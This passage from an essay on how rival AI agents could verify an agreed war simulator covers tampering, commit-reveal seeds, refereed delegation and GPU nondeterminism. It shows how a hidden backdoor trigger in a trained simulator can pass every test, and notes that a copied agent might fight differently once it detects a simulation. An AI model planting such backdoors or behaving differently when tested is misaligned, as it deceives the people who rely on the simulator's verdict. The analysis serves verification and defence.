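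Past wars also can't show whether a simulator favours A, because A did not fight in them. They could show that it overrates large armies or new weapons, and B could then check whether A's forces have either. AI agents could produce more relevant cases by fighting thousands of small contests on isolated computers. That would provide enough cases for testing, though small contests may still not predict a full war.

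### Tampering that passes every test

All these tests can detect an unintended bias, because it should show up in many cases. But someone who tampers with a simulator can confine the bias to the one case that matters. Suppose A's accomplice alters the simulator to give 8 extra points to any side whose description contains an unusual combination of details, and otherwise to return its best forecast. A then includes that combination in its real description.

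Past conflicts do not contain the combination, so the rigged simulator does as well on them as an unrigged one would. If one invented description in a million contains it by chance, 10,000 test runs have only about a 1% chance of including it. Even a side-swap test on the two real descriptions does not reveal the rigging, because the combination moves with A's forces. Those forces get 68 under both names, as they did with the overrated drones. More tests of this kind would only make B more confident in a rigged simulator.

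B would do better to make small changes to A's real description. If rounding 612 missiles to 610 lowers the verdict from 68 to 60, something is wrong. The sides could also agree to round every figure before the simulator reads it, so that A can't hide a signal in the last digits.

This would not help if the signal were something that ought to matter. Suppose the accomplice chooses submarines, which only A has. A's chance should fall when B removes them from the description, so if it falls by 15 points, B may not know that it should have fallen by only 7. A careful attacker would choose a signal like this. In any case, testing alone can't rule out a hidden backdoor in a trained model, so B also needs evidence about how the builder made the model.

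### Equal approval and accuracy

The tests so far treat a simulator as neutral if it returns the best honest forecast. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a different standard for answers to controversial political questions. Under this standard, an answer is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and would measure it with surveys.

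Stray does not think accuracy is enough to make an AI system neutral, because a system can mislead people using only true facts, for example by leaving out the ones that help one side. Stray also thinks a neutral system may sometimes change people's minds, since good arguments ought to persuade them. In a 2024 experiment, conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. By Stray's reasoning, that does not prove the models were biased. A system trained to have no effect on votes might hide good arguments or even lie.

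Equal approval is practical for rivals because they can measure it without fighting a war, but it is a poor standard for the verdict itself. Suppose the best forecast gives A a 90% chance of winning, while A's supporters think the chance is 95% and B's think it is 70%. Each group's approval starts at 100% and falls by 2 percentage points for every point the verdict is worse for its side than the group expected. A verdict of 90% then gets 90% approval from A's supporters and 60% from B's. A verdict of 82.5% gets 75% from both, so it is the neutral one by Stray's definition, even though the best forecast is 90%.

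If fighting would take 5 points from A, war is worth 85 to A at the true odds, so A would rather fight than accept 82.5. The accurate verdict of 90 would leave A better off than war. It would also leave B better off if fighting would take any points from B, since B would keep 10 and could expect less than that from war. When one side is much stronger, a correct forecast favors that side, and changing the verdict to please the weaker side can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

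B's supporters could also gain by overstating their optimism. If they claimed to believe A's chance was 50%, the verdict with equal approval would fall to 72.5. Even honest surveys could be misleading, since committed partisans tend to see fair coverage as hostile. If each side is a single agent, there are no percentages to compare. Equal approval then means only that both agents accept the verdict, and they would accept any figure in the bargaining range.

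Stray designed the standard for answers that can include several points of view. The rules behind a single number can include them, even though the number itself can't. Before anyone runs the simulator, each side could say whether those rules fairly represent its forces and way of fighting. B could then object to the earlier rule that counted missiles but ignored hackers, even though that rule would pass the side-swap test.

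## Running the simulator so that neither side can alter the result

After two rivals agree on a simulator, whoever runs it can still change the result without altering the agreed design. Most defences against this come from cryptography, where researchers have proved what each method can achieve, and from experiments on how precisely computers can reproduce an AI model's calculations. None of the experiments involved forecasting a war.

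### How an operator can bend the verdict

Suppose A operates the simulator. A could run a different program from the one both sides approved, or change a figure in B's description. A could also run the approved program on the correct inputs with many random seeds and report only the run that suited it best. B could repeat that run and find nothing wrong, because the program does return that result from that seed.

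The table shows A's average gain from choosing among several results. In the first case, each result comes from a single run of a hundred simulated wars and has a standard deviation of about 5 points; in the second, each is the average of a hundred such runs.

| Results A chooses from | Gain if each is one run | Gain if each averages 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 0.8 points |
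| 100 | 12.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 1.6 points |

Averaging helps only if the sides decide beforehand which runs will count. If A could make 1,000 runs and average the best hundred, it would gain about 8.8 points. The sides also have to set the number of runs in advance, or A could watch the average and stop when it was ahead.

### Fixing the program, the inputs and the seed

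A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. With a reproducible build, both sides can make the running program from its source code and confirm that they have the same fingerprint. They could then proceed as follows:

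1. Both sides publish the fingerprint of the program, the number of runs and the rule for counting the results.
2. Each side publishes a fingerprint of its description, and then both hand over the descriptions.
3. Each side picks a secret number and publishes its fingerprint.
4. Both sides reveal their numbers and combine them into the seed, from which the program works out the seed for every run.
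5. Both sides run everything and compare verdicts.

The agents have to submit their descriptions before they learn the seed. Even a trivial change to a description might change how the simulated battles turn out, so if A knew the seed first, it could try hundreds of such changes and submit the version that gave it the best result.

A fingerprint can also reveal a secret that has few possible values. If A published the fingerprint of a file that contained only its number of missiles, B could compute the fingerprint of every number up to 10,000 and see which one matched. The usual remedy, which *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) describes, is to add a long random number to the file before taking the fingerprint, and later reveal the file and the random number together.

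The fingerprints should cover everything that reaches the model, including text the software adds automatically. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for one language model inserts a date into every request. When their tests ran over two days, the change of date alone altered the output for up to 37.6% of prompts.

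The secret numbers in steps 3 and 4 stop either side from choosing the seed. Suppose they run from 0 to 999, and the sides add them and keep the last three digits. If A picked 217 and B picked 905, the seed is 122. To get a seed of 400 instead, A would have had to pick 495, but it had to publish its number's fingerprint before it knew B's number. As long as one side picks at random, every seed is equally likely, whatever the other side does. Real secret numbers have to be far longer, because B could find a three-digit number by checking all thousand possibilities against A's fingerprint. Making the seed this way also protects B if the builder hid a rule in the program that favours A on one particular seed.

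*Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (Mell, Kelsey and Shook, 2019) describes the same method but combines the numbers with exclusive-or, which gives zero whenever the two numbers are the same. A could then force a seed of zero by copying B's fingerprint, waiting for B to reveal its number, and revealing the same number. The sides can prevent this by rejecting identical fingerprints.

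### If one side refuses to reveal its number

One side has to reveal its number first. If B does, A can work out the seed and run the simulator in private. If A dislikes the verdict, it can claim that a computer failure destroyed its number, a trick that Mell and colleagues call hitting the reset button. If the sides then start again with new numbers, A gets a second chance at a favorable seed. That second chance gains A about 2 points on average if the verdict comes from one run of a hundred wars, and about 0.2 points if it comes from the average of a hundred such runs.

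Exchanging more messages reduces this advantage but can't remove it. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping* (Beimel, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1986 proof by Cleve about two parties who flip a coin by sending messages over *r* rounds. If the honest party has to produce a result even when the other quits, the dishonest party can bias the coin by an amount proportional to 1/*r*. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomises the order in which participants reveal, but with two sides, one still has to go last.

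Rivals can punish a side that quits, which avoids the problem Cleve identified. Mell and colleagues mention a service in which anyone who fails to reveal a number loses a deposit. The deposit has to exceed what A could gain from a new seed after a bad verdict, not just what A would gain on average. With one run, A might see a verdict 10 points below the mean and expect to gain 10 by starting again. With a hundred runs, the verdict would almost never be more than 2 points below the mean, so a deposit worth 2 points of the stakes would be enough.

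Mell and colleagues also describe ways to make refusing to reveal a number pointless. Each side could lock its number in a puzzle that anyone can solve with an hour of computing, and the deadline for revealing could be five minutes. A could then delay the seed by refusing, but B would eventually recover A's number. Another method deals with the excuse that a computer failure lost the number. A makes a chain of numbers, each the fingerprint of the next, and reveals them in order, so each number it reveals commits it to the following one. A can rebuild the whole chain from the last number, so if it has agreed to store that number somewhere safe, a computer failure does not excuse it from revealing the rest.

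### Finding the false step when two runs disagree

If B runs the simulator itself, it doesn't have to trust A's report of the result. But both sides can run the full simulation only if each is allowed to see the other's description. If the descriptions must stay secret, the sides would need private computation or trusted hardware to hide them during the run.

Suppose both sides run the program, and A reports 66 while B reports 60. Whoever holds the deposits does not know which side to believe, and may not have a computer powerful enough to repeat the run. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposes a method for this kind of problem, called refereed delegation, that lets a referee with very little computing power find out who is wrong.

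A program runs as a series of small steps, and both sides can take a fingerprint of the computer's memory after each one. Suppose the run took a billion steps, and A and B agree on the state of the memory at the start but disagree on it at the end. The referee asks both for the fingerprint from halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch, and after 30 rounds a single step remains, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The sides agree on the state before that step but not after it. The referee carries out the step, which may be no more than adding two numbers, and sees who got it wrong.

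Lying about the states in between doesn't help A. If B is honest, all of B's fingerprints are correct, so the last state both sides agree on is also correct. A's next state must be wrong because it differs from B's.

Canetti and colleagues showed that the referee always gets the right answer if at least one party is honest and nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. They also built a working version for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

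The method needs at least one honest party, and rivals are more likely than most groups to include one, because B has every reason to expose a false verdict that favours A. The method can still fail if both cheat. If A falsifies an early step and B a late one, the referee finds the early one, rules against A and accepts B's false verdict. The sides could guard against this by giving A some time to submit an honest run and challenge B's result. They also need computers that won't fail in the same way. If both sides use chips from a manufacturer that secretly favours A, both computers may return the same false verdict, and the referee will have no dispute to settle.

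#### Verde

An AI model makes this search harder because its state can take up many gigabytes, and fingerprinting that much data after every step would be slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. Its method first finds the training step at which the two sides diverge, then the operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Finding the training step doesn't require halving. Each side saves fewer than a hundred states at a time and sends all their fingerprints at once, then repeats the disputed stretch, saving states at closer intervals.

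If each side saves 20 states at each stage, it has to repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. Saving 100 states reduces this to about 1% but takes several terabytes of storage for a model with eight billion parameters. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

*Verde* can check training as well as the final forecast. If A trained the simulator by a procedure both sides had agreed on, B could repeat the training and prove any departure from that procedure. This would make it much harder for A to plant a backdoor during training, though it would not help if the agreed data already contained one.

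The largest slowdown comes from making different computers give exactly the same results. In tests by Arun and colleagues, running a language model with a billion parameters this way took 58% longer on a large chip and 218% longer on a smaller one. Training it took 67% longer on the large chip and 374% longer on the smaller one. They tested their method only on models that fit on a single chip.

The alternative is a cryptographic proof, which lets even one distrusted operator show that it ran the program correctly. According to Arun and colleagues, making such a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Researchers have since been reducing this overhead, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. If the simulator was small, even the older overhead might be acceptable for a single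 verdict on which a war depends.

### Why identical models give different answers

Refereed delegation works only if two honest runs always match, but runs of AI models often differ even when the program, inputs and seed are the same.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The correct answer is 0.002. One NVIDIA chip returns 0.0020, but another returns 0 because it loses the small numbers when it adds them to the large ones.

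A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and, in the simplest setting, chooses the one with the highest score. A rounding difference can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied, and the rest of the text may then differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times in this setting. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

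Thinking Machines traced the differences to how busy the computer was. A server handles several requests at once, and the size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When the researchers kept the order the same for every group size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

An operator can blame an altered result on these differences. If A reports 63 and B's computer returns 60, A can say that its chips round differently, and B can't tell whether this is true. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers this kind of plausible deniability in agreements between rival nations to limit AI development.

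#### Making the runs match exactly

Cooper and colleagues ran three small language models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. They then fixed the order of the additions in the parts of the model that do most of the arithmetic. The differences disappeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one maths problem still produced different text but the same final answer.

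Another approach is to let the operator use any chip and reproduce that chip's rounding afterwards. Badash and colleagues worked out how several NVIDIA chips round and add, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya extended this to the other calculations in a small language model and matched the results of four types of NVIDIA chip. The operator doesn't have to slow down, but it must record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it handled at once. With that record there is only one correct result, so A can no longer blame rounding. The method doesn't work if the software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, but Cankaya found this only in a few models with compressed weights.

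Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on ordinary processors is slow, so B might check only a random sample of the wars. Suppose the verdict comes from 10,000 simulated wars, and A publishes every result before B chooses which to check. To raise the verdict by 8 points, A has to falsify about 800 results. If B repeats 50 wars, it has more than a 98% chance of finding at least one false result. To raise the verdict by 1 point, A has to falsify only about 100 results, and B would have to repeat about 300 wars for a 95% chance of finding one.

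The sides could instead accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit on how far each operation in a model may depart from the expected result. In the paper's tests, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded when the limit was the largest theoretically possible rounding error, but none succeeded under tighter limits based on measurements of real chips. The system added only 0.3% to the running time, but some disputes go to a committee with an honest majority, which two rivals would have trouble assembling.

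Exact repeatability is well advanced for language models but not for every kind of AI. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several methods that make text models repeatable but reports no known equivalent that has been evaluated for models that turn text into images. If the simulator is an ordinary program, its builder can avoid rounding differences by using whole numbers or by always adding in the same order.

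### Whether a copy is genuine

If B can run the agreed simulator itself, it doesn't need to know what program A ran. The problem is harder when the input includes a program. The most accurate description of an AI agent may be a copy of the agent, which the simulator could have fight a copy of its rival. B then needs to know whether the copy it received is really A. A fingerprint can't prove this, because A could publish the fingerprint of a fake.

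B could put the same thousand questions to A and to the copy. Results that matched to the last digit would be strong evidence that A had the program it handed over. But A could use that program to answer the questions and a stronger one to fight the war. Even a genuine copy might realize it was in a simulation and fight differently. A would also take a risk, because B could study the copy for weaknesses before deciding whether to accept the verdict.

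Some chips can certify which program they have loaded. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this requires trust in the manufacturer and how it manages its cryptographic keys, and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. That limited protection is a serious weakness if A owns the building where the chip is kept. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a particular set of weights. B could then be sure which model had answered its questions, but would still have to inspect A's computers to find out whether A had another model.

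### A faithful run of a biased simulator

Running a biased simulator correctly still produces a biased result. If both sides approve the simulator that overrates drones, both computers will output 68 instead of 60, and a referee who checks every step will find no mistake.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes how a judge with little computing power can use two competing parties to choose between two models based on their accuracy. Each party could promote a different model. The parties tell the judge what each model predicts in a number of cases and what the truth is. If they disagree, the judge checks one disputed answer directly, for example by paying for a laboratory experiment on a protein, and trusts the party that was right. If one party is honest, this single check can be enough to choose a model almost as accurate as the better of the two.

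In those cases, the honest party has to know the truth or be able to find it out. Rivals could use the method for parts of a simulator that they can test, such as a missile's stated range. But neither side knows who would win the war, and they could check that directly only by fighting it.
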